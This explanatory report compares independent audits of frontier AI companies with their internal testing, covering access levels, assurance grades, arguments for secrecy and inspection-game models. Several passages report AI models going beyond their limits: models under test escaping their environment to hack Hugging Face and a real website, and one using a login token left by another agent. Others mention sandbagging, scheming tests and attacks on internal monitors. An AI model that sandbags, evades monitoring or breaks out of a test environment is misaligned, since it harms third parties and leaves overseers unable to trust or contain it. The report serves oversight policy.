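# External audit versus rapid internal development as ways to keep AI systems safe

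## Who checks AI systems, and what counts as an outside check

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, and do most of the safety testing on them. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and for signs that a model might act against the wishes of the people running it. They add safeguards, release the system, watch how people use it and fix problems. This cycle is called internal iteration.

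Critics say that a company under commercial pressure should not be the only judge of its own product. They want independent auditors, governments or the public to check it as well. Defenders of the present arrangement reply that outsiders are slow, know too little and may leak secrets. Much of the dispute depends on which outsiders people have in mind, since an "outside check" can mean anything from a person typing questions into a model for a few days to a team with access to the whole company for years.

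### One model, from training to correction

While a company trains a new language model, it saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and its staff test them. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, the usual procedure has two stages, both carried out by company staff. They first measure whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

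They need not all answer to the same managers, though. Listed companies, banks and public bodies normally have an internal audit function, a team that stays out of the work it checks and reports directly to the board on whether the organisation's controls are working. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what such a team would do at an AI company. It could check the model itself, including whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can really do. It could also check the systems around the model, such as who can reach unreleased versions and whether thieves could copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Or it could check governance, such as whether anyone can override a rule that should hold back a release. Checks on the model give the most direct evidence but become outdated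 fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards. Findings about governance last longer and interfere less with releases.

A company can hire an outside firm to do its internal audit, but the firm still reports to the board. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but they can choose who does the work. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that checks at frontier companies went beyond particular technical claims to cover how the companies govern themselves.

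Next comes internal deployment, when employees start using the model in their own work. This can begin well before the public knows that the model exists. Harm is already possible, since an employee can misuse the model, an intruder can steal it, or the model can take damaging actions inside the company's own systems. Outside testers often get involved later. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether outside tests came before internal use. One company completed its outside safety tests before broad internal use and another completed them after. A third had finished the outside tests for hacking ability, for the model's awareness of its own situation and for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave the model. One newer exception is a three-week exercise listed in *Updates*,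 the news page of METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents. In it, a METR staff member attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

Before releasing a model, a company may give outsiders a version to test. Some of these outsiders are paid contractors. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and payment never depends on the results. METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, though it does accept free use of their models. Government bodies also test models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outsiders may rerun or review the company's own tests or try their own methods, all of which test a safety claim to some extent. They may also just provide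 expertise the company lacks, which adds to its knowledge without checking its claims.

After release, anyone with an account can probe the model. But the public can test only the finished product with its safeguards in place, so they learn little about what the model could do if those safeguards failed. Limits on the number of queries can also keep them from collecting enough results for reliable statistics. Meanwhile, the company keeps changing the product. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models can alter the risk even though the product's name stays the same, and earlier test results then describe a version no longer in use. The main strength of internal iteration is that the company sees these changes first and can reverse them without asking anyone.

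### Evaluators and auditors

Most outside checks to date have been external evaluations, in which people outside the company test a model, usually with limited access. An external audit is broader. The auditor uses non-public information to check the company's safety claims and practices against a standard, and looks at the organisation as well as the model. An evaluator might report that a model never produced a working cyberattack in three weeks of trying. An auditor would also want to know whether the company released the same model it handed over, whether it followed its own release rules, and whether it was running a riskier version internally. METR once drew this distinction in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said it had not intended to claim to have "audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

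An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 partly fit this description. A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

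An assessor's independence depends as much on who controls the report as on who pays for it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and they classify the output of unreleased models as confidential. In the autumn study, Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company used this right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this, so readers could at least tell that something was missing.

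### Degrees of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

An evaluator with black-box access can send queries to a model and read its answers. Sometimes the company also shares the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. This helps evaluators detect sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that some cases of sandbagging may be visible only in the reasoning. Grey-box access gives the evaluator some of the model's internal information, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator with white-box access can read the activations, the numbers passing through the network, and can retrain the model to see whether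 it still behaves well.

Access to a company's documents and staff gives outsiders information that they can't get from any number of queries to the model. They can learn from internal test results what the company has already tried and where its blind spots may be. They can learn from interviews how people actually make decisions, which may differ from the written policy, for example if a manager waived a test.

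The time evaluators get also varies a good deal. Some outside reviews last more than 20 working days, but the UK institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes: black-box for a minor update, grey-box for a significant jump in ability, and white-box where the decision to release depends on the result. They expect evaluators with deeper access to miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms, so a company with a safe model also has something to gain from granting that access.

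A company also takes risks when it gives outside evaluators access. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and company staff have to spend time supporting the visitors. Access can also be stolen from evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was only for public models and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

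### The four AI Assurance Levels

How far to trust an audit depends on more than what the auditor saw. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. The launch came with a proposal for four grades of audit, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

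| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its reasoning visible and safeguards on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; full safety arguments, decision records and incident history; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
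| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one in use, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. From AAL-3 upwards, the audit has to catch most deliberate deception, and someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and is intended for uses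 such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and AVERI recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-1 is a modest standard, which Fortune likens to the external evaluations that companies already commission. Brundage and AVERI count a 2025 METR review among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR had earlier been reluctant to use the word "audit".

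The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of the flagship product can still give a misleading picture of the company's safety. The product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions and fewer filters is dangerous.

### Whether a claim is true and whether a risk is acceptable

Several AI companies now publish risk reports, in which they assess how dangerous their models are and argue that the risk is acceptable. An outside reviewer can ask whether a report's conclusion is true and, separately, whether the evidence supports it. Reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR again agreed that catastrophic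 risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Neither review settles whether anyone ought to run a low risk of catastrophe. Suppose an auditor correctly estimates that a model adds one chance in ten thousand per year of a mass-casualty attack. Whether to accept that risk for the sake of faster medical research, for example, depends on how one weighs gains to some people against danger to others, most of whom never agreed to the risk. An auditor's training gives no special authority to make that judgment.

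For now, the companies mostly decide how much risk to accept. In the two-stage procedure that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' written safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Where a framework sets no limit in advance, an auditor cannot hold the company to one.

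Democratic oversight is control by legislatures, regulators, courts or citizens' bodies that answer to the public and not to the company. Under closed governance, its opposite, a small group inside a company or government makes the safety decisions and discloses little. A government laboratory that tests a model and returns the results to the developer is doing external evaluation, but this becomes democratic oversight only when a public body can act on the results. Public bodies have started to call for audits. Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Deciding what counts as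 a pass is harder than ordering an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for public regulation because it leaves the thresholds, measurement methods and assessing institutions largely for policymakers to develop.

### What has to be compared

The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage's group both describe outside checks as a complement to a company's own testing, and hardly anyone proposes to replace that testing. The useful comparison is between a company working alone and the same company with a particular kind of outsider added, at a particular stage and with a particular degree of access. These arrangements can be compared by how many serious flaws they find, how soon they find them, how much delay they add, and what grounds they give outsiders to believe the results.

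A count of the flaws an outside auditor finds can overstate the audit's value, because the company might have found some of them in time anyway, and finding a flaw improves safety only if someone fixes it. How much an audit delays a release depends on the audit's design. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so an audit as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would take up about 70% of it. That is a long delay if the release has to wait for the audit. An audit that runs alongside the release adds little delay, but its findings arrive when people are already using the model.

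The public's reasons for trusting a company don't always match how well its systems have been checked. A company might find every serious flaw before anyone outside could and still give the public no way to tell it from a careless competitor. Conversely, a respected auditor might approve a system after a shallow look. Both cases expose outsiders to a trust failure, an event that proves a company's assurances wrong or removes the reasons for relying on them. The kind of harm also matters. Thousands of users will come across a chatbot's bad medical advice, and the company can correct it the same week, but no later correction can undo the theft of a model's weights.

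## The arguments that urgency justifies closed governance

Defenders of closed governance say that powerful AI is coming soon, that the wrong people might build it first, and that there is no time to involve outsiders. Hardly any of them defend it for its own sake. Their argument confuses speed, which means going ahead without waiting for approval, with secrecy, which means keeping outsiders from knowing what one is doing. Urgency may be a good reason for speed without being any reason for secrecy, since a company can have either without the other. It could release a model the day it finishes training and publish every test result with it, or it could keep a model for a year and tell nobody.

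Five arguments come up most often. The last column of the table gives the most that the premises could justify if they were true.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Less careful rivals are close behind, and whoever leads will shape what follows | A careful company should not wait for outside approval | Speed |
| Learning from use | Some flaws appear only when many people use a system | Releasing and correcting beats auditing first | Speed |
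| Expertise | Judging a model takes knowledge that only its builders have | The builders should be the judges | Control by insiders |
| Leaks | Every outsider with access is one more way for secrets or dangerous abilities to escape | Outsiders should stay out | Secrecy |
| Slow institutions | A model changes before an audit or a law is finished | People who can keep up should decide | Speed |

### A less careful rival may get there first

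An Anthropic policy paper on how the contest between the US and China might look in 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rules out a pause partly on this ground: "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." American companies also worry about falling behind each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down.

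Critics of this argument doubt that safety work takes enough time to matter. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the effect so small that "even the sign is uncertain". The delay depends on the kind of check. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An audit that stopped all work for three months would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. Researchers use formal race models to study how much danger a slower leader adds.

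A better reply is that competition gives companies a reason to let outsiders in. Each lab would be more willing to slow down if it could be sure that the others were slowing down too, and a closed company can only promise that it is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes this point about embedded evaluators, calling them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. This doesn't help against a rival that refuses inspection, so the case for speed still holds there. Even then, being in a hurry gives a company no reason to hide its safety results from the public at home.

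### Real use reveals what testing misses

OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that no amount of testing would let the company predict every way people will use or abuse its technology. OpenAI therefore planned to release systems gradually, with safeguards, to a widening group of people and learn from what happened. The paper also says that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops.

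The premise is sound in that no audit team can try everything that millions of users will try. But the doctrine only works if someone notices the failure, can tell what caused it and can still repair the damage. Companies do not always notice their failures. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic found out. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

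A company also can't learn from public use about a model it hasn't released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test, one of them unreleased, had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI slowed down in response, temporarily pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on some of its latest models. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also slowed down because of early evidence that an upcoming model might cross its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

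Iterative deployment is a self-defeating argument for secrecy. Its whole benefit comes from exposing a system to people outside the company, and those people can learn more from a failure if they know what the company expected to happen.

### Only insiders understand the systems

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and that nobody in government could get it right. He argued that the industry should therefore draw the first limits and that government could build rules around them. The Frontier Model Forum argues more mildly that internal teams know their systems deeply, that few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely, and that assessors' results are hard to compare without common technical standards.

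Outsiders know less than developers partly because companies withhold information, so their lack of knowledge is a weak reason to exclude them. Freedman and Hadfield argue that groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have the talent, but that nothing yet requires or rewards independent evaluation. They have a stake in the argument because they are promoting a bill in Congress that would license independent verifiers. But the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, also says that outside assessors who rerun a company's tests may find mistakes in how the company ran them, or find that small changes in wording alter the results in ways its own team never explored. In highly specialised or classified fields, the developer may lack necessary expertise that outsiders have.

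Insiders also admit to large gaps in what they know. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind employee who says that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". If the builders can't answer that question, their expertise gives them less authority to settle it alone. Even where they are the best judges, their expertise is a reason to let them judge, and they can do so in public.

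### Outside access leaks secrets

Of the five arguments, only this one directly supports secrecy, and there is evidence for it. On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents on its own systems.

In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a bug in the app disabled the login check without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software send queries to a company's models. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to send about $600,000 worth of queries to public models. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations involve heavy use and strange error messages, and because the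 developer had given it free credits, so no bill arrived. There was also no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool through a public website. A bug in the tool made it possible to read unpublished evaluation data, and the database wrongly contained some sensitive output from AI models. METR took the tool offline early in the attack, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and reported it. The hackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

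METR calls both incidents near-misses and has since hired a head of security. The incidents confirm that an evaluator gives attackers another target, possibly an easier one than the company. They also show that the risk depends on what the evaluator holds. The stolen key gave access only to models that were already public, because METR keeps companies' secrets behind separate barriers. The May incident is more worrying, since one of those barriers had failed and METR was lucky in who found the flaw.

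Outside tests can also let the model itself do damage. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes two cases. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had switched off some safeguards to measure how well models could hack, and had deliberately given them internet access to fetch tools. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. Two involved an OpenAI model, which among other things used a login token that another company's agent had left in public view. The institute's monitoring picked up the activity three days after the tests began, and staff contained it within about an hour. In the second case, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The fictional target shared its name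 with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August and traced it to an outside tester's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review rather than shutting testers out. The review covers how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a test must stop. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published principles for outside assessors in September, including one that gives it time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Software companies often ask for the same temporary secrecy when someone finds a flaw in their products.

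These arguments are a good reason to control outside access but a poor reason to refuse it. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own testing, so keeping tests in-house does not guarantee that models stay contained. The information that needs protecting is also fairly narrow: model weights, training methods and unfixed flaws. It does not include whether a company followed its own release rules or how many incidents it had last year. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* judges the commercial and geopolitical worries about sharing technical information to be "manageable". It argues that most frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry-wide measures of AI capabilities.

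### Audits and laws are too slow

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei contrasts their slowness with the progress of AI models, which four years earlier could hardly write a sensible line of code and now do most of the programming at the leading labs. A law that names particular tests may be out of date before it takes effect, and the same is true of an audit of one version of a model.

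Part 2 of Amodei's essay nevertheless calls for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A legislature can require these things without knowing what next year's models will be like, just as it can require a company to keep accounts without knowing what it will sell. Embedded evaluators also see each new version when the staff do, so their work goes out of date more slowly than a one-off test.

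Companies also partly choose the speed of change, which the argument treats as fixed. Amodei suggests a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. The rule would slow the development that auditors are trying to keep up with.

### Proposals for a secret state project

Some people who fear rivals and leaks go further and conclude that a government should develop AI in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that AI companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies and that no start-up was fit to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project with a few hundred researchers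 in a secure location, and argued that a comfortable lead over China would give the project time to get safety right. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to human-level AI.

One objection is that the project would not stay secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice a project of that size and might sabotage it before it succeeded. Eric Schmidt also thought outsiders could not understand AI, so someone can distrust government expertise without supporting a secret project.

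The more basic objection concerns power. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson were unsure whether merging the companies' efforts into one would improve security or make the race less intense, but they tentatively opposed it because it would concentrate so much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how that power could be abused. Someone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders with exclusive access to highly capable AI could replace them with systems built to be loyal only to those leaders, and secrecy would make such loyalties harder for others to discover.

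Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, added a safety objection in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He argued that a secret project would leave the hardest technical problem in the field to a small group under pressure, cut off from most of the scientists who might spot their mistakes. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the project using its lead to work on safety, but outsiders could not know whether it did.

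In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposes letting the government block dangerous models through a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports this power but expects disputed judgement calls anyway, because the science of measuring AI risk is still so weak. Lifland still prefers this to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work on the public's behalf.

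### Insiders who conclude that AI should slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The argument about rivals rests on the same premises, but the signatories instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

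The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the statement easier to sign. The Decoder notes that they disagree with one another. IFP, a think tank, separates the statement into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who doubts the first claim could still accept the third as a precaution.

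The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Support among other employees is less clear. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, tied the request to openness, writing that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the statement played down the danger. Soares doubted that the "oversight" it mentions would be much use against machines that improve themselves.

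In early September the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to slow down together. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei's first essay followed later that month. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause pointless because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan started with Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded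 evaluators, followed by coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian states. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his admission that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that rivals reacted warmly: Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei about the commercial race but objected that his company was winning it and preparing to go public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), replied that bank supervisors get results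 only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

Part 2, published on 30 November, partly met this objection by calling for legislation. It also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage that gives the delay as six weeks or more, from November to January. Its main purposes were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial"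 in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure for the effect on progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. If it kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, the project's median estimate is that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by roughly two months and the second by roughly three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

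Anthropic said it wanted the delay to give it time to improve security and alignment, which the two-to-three-day figure does not measure. The figure does suggest that six weeks of preparation before a training run can delay progress very little, which weakens the claim that companies in a race have no time for outside checks. A company may still lose far more in sales than in capabilities if its product is late. Lifland concludes that pauses of this size are far too short. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. It wants research to resume only if China refuses, and then as slowly as the race allows.

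## What simple models say about delay, detection and racing

Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on what a company gains by waiting. Simple mathematical models show which quantities matter most and where a plausible argument depends on a hidden assumption. They can't settle the question, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

### When an outside check is worth the wait

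Suppose a company has finished its own tests and can either release a model now or hold it back for an outside check. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw that survived the internal tests, d the chance that the outsider finds such a flaw, and L the loss that finding it would avert. The check takes t weeks, and each week of delay costs c. On average it prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

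p × d × L > c × t

In a purely illustrative example, one candidate release in ten has a serious flaw and internal tests catch 80% of these, so p, the chance that a release still has an undetected flaw, is 2%. The outsider finds 60% of the flaws that remain. If a week's delay causes a loss of one unit (c = 1) and an undetected flaw causes a loss of 500 units, the outside check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 units, so it is worth waiting up to six weeks for. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

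| Situation | p | d | L | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 60% | 500 | 6 weeks |
| The outsider repeats the company's tests | 2% | 10% | 500 | 1 week |
| Quick withdrawal of the model would avert nine-tenths of the loss anyway | 2% | 60% | 50 | 0.6 weeks |
| Internal tests catch only half of the flaws | 5% | 60% | 500 | 15 weeks |

With the starting figures, holding a release for an audit as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would not be worth it, because L would have to be above about 917.

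The second row shows why independent errors matter. The company's tests catch 80% of flaws. An outsider who repeats those tests catches the same 80% plus a tenth of the rest, or 82% in total. An outsider with different methods might catch only 60% of all flaws, but also 60% of those the company missed. If the company ran its own tests properly, the first outsider adds 2% of all flaws to what the company found and the second adds 12%, even though the first has the higher overall catch rate.

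The third row is the best case for learning from real use, because the flaw is noticed quickly and the harm can be undone. For stolen weights, L stays at 500 and the six-week figure does not change. It therefore makes sense to delay a release to check for irreversible harms, and to check for ordinary errors after the release.

The delay that a check justifies also depends on whose losses count. If nine-tenths of the harm would fall on people outside the company, a check that justifies a six-week delay when everyone's losses are counted justifies only 0.6 weeks when the company counts just its own. A company acting rationally in its own interest can therefore release too early.

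The formula leaves out false alarms. If the outsider wrongly flags 5% of sound models and each false alarm adds four weeks, the average delay rises by about 0.2 weeks. The formula also assumes that someone fixes whatever the outsider finds, that nothing leaks, and that every week of delay does the same harm, which may be untrue when a rival is close behind. It treats p as fixed, although a company may test more carefully if it expects someone to check.

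### How often inspectors have to look

Game theorists study that last effect with inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and to detect any that still happen as soon and as reliably as possible.

Let g be what a developer gains by skimping on safety, for example by skipping a test to release sooner. Let F be what it loses if an inspector catches it, and r the chance that a release is inspected. If inspections always uncover skimping, skimping brings in g and costs r × F on average, so the developer does better by complying when r is greater than g/F. With a gain of $2 million and a penalty of $20 million, inspecting slightly more than one release in ten is enough to deter skimping. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations in the releases they inspect, they have to inspect more than one in five.

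When F is near zero, deterrence fails. With a penalty of $1 million, g/F is 2, and skimping would be profitable even if every release were inspected. F is close to zero for outside evaluators who work by invitation and can't impose penalties. They can still find flaws, so their work keeps its value in the delay formula, but the prospect of their visit gives the company little reason to behave differently.

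Lost reputation can deter skimping in place of a fine. Suppose public news of skimping would cost the developer $40 million in lost business. If half of such findings become public, the expected penalty is $20 million, the same as the fine above. If the developer can keep 98% of them quiet, the expected penalty falls to $0.8 million and skimping pays again. An evaluator's right to publish is therefore part of the penalty, and a right to redact embarrassing findings weakens it. The threat of lost reputation works only if customers, investors or staff care about the violation and can go elsewhere.

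The inspection rate has been fixed so far, but it can vary if inspectors decide each time whether a visit is worthwhile. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes the standard game of this kind, between an employer and a worker. The worker saves effort g by shirking but loses the wage w if the employer checks, and each check costs the employer h. If the worker never shirked, the employer would stop checking, and the worker would then start to shirk. Both therefore act unpredictably, with the employer checking with probability g/w and the worker shirking with probability h/w. The probability of shirking depends on the cost of a check and the wage, but not on the effort saved by shirking.

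Tsebelis (1990) used this logic to argue that, under many conditions, heavier penalties do not reduce crime. In the AI example, doubling the penalty to $40 million halves the inspection rate needed for deterrence, to 5%. If inspectors cut back to that rate, skimping is as common as before. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game using empirical findings and concluded that the severity of punishment may matter after all.

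An inspector can avoid this problem by committing in advance to a rate of inspection. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with fewer visits than periods to cover, facing an opponent who can count the visits. If the inspector can commit, the opponent obeys the rules until the last visit, after which it no longer risks being caught. A law that requires annual audits, like the one in Illinois, is such a commitment, but a company that has just passed an audit knows roughly when the next one is due. Unannounced visits would remove that advantage.

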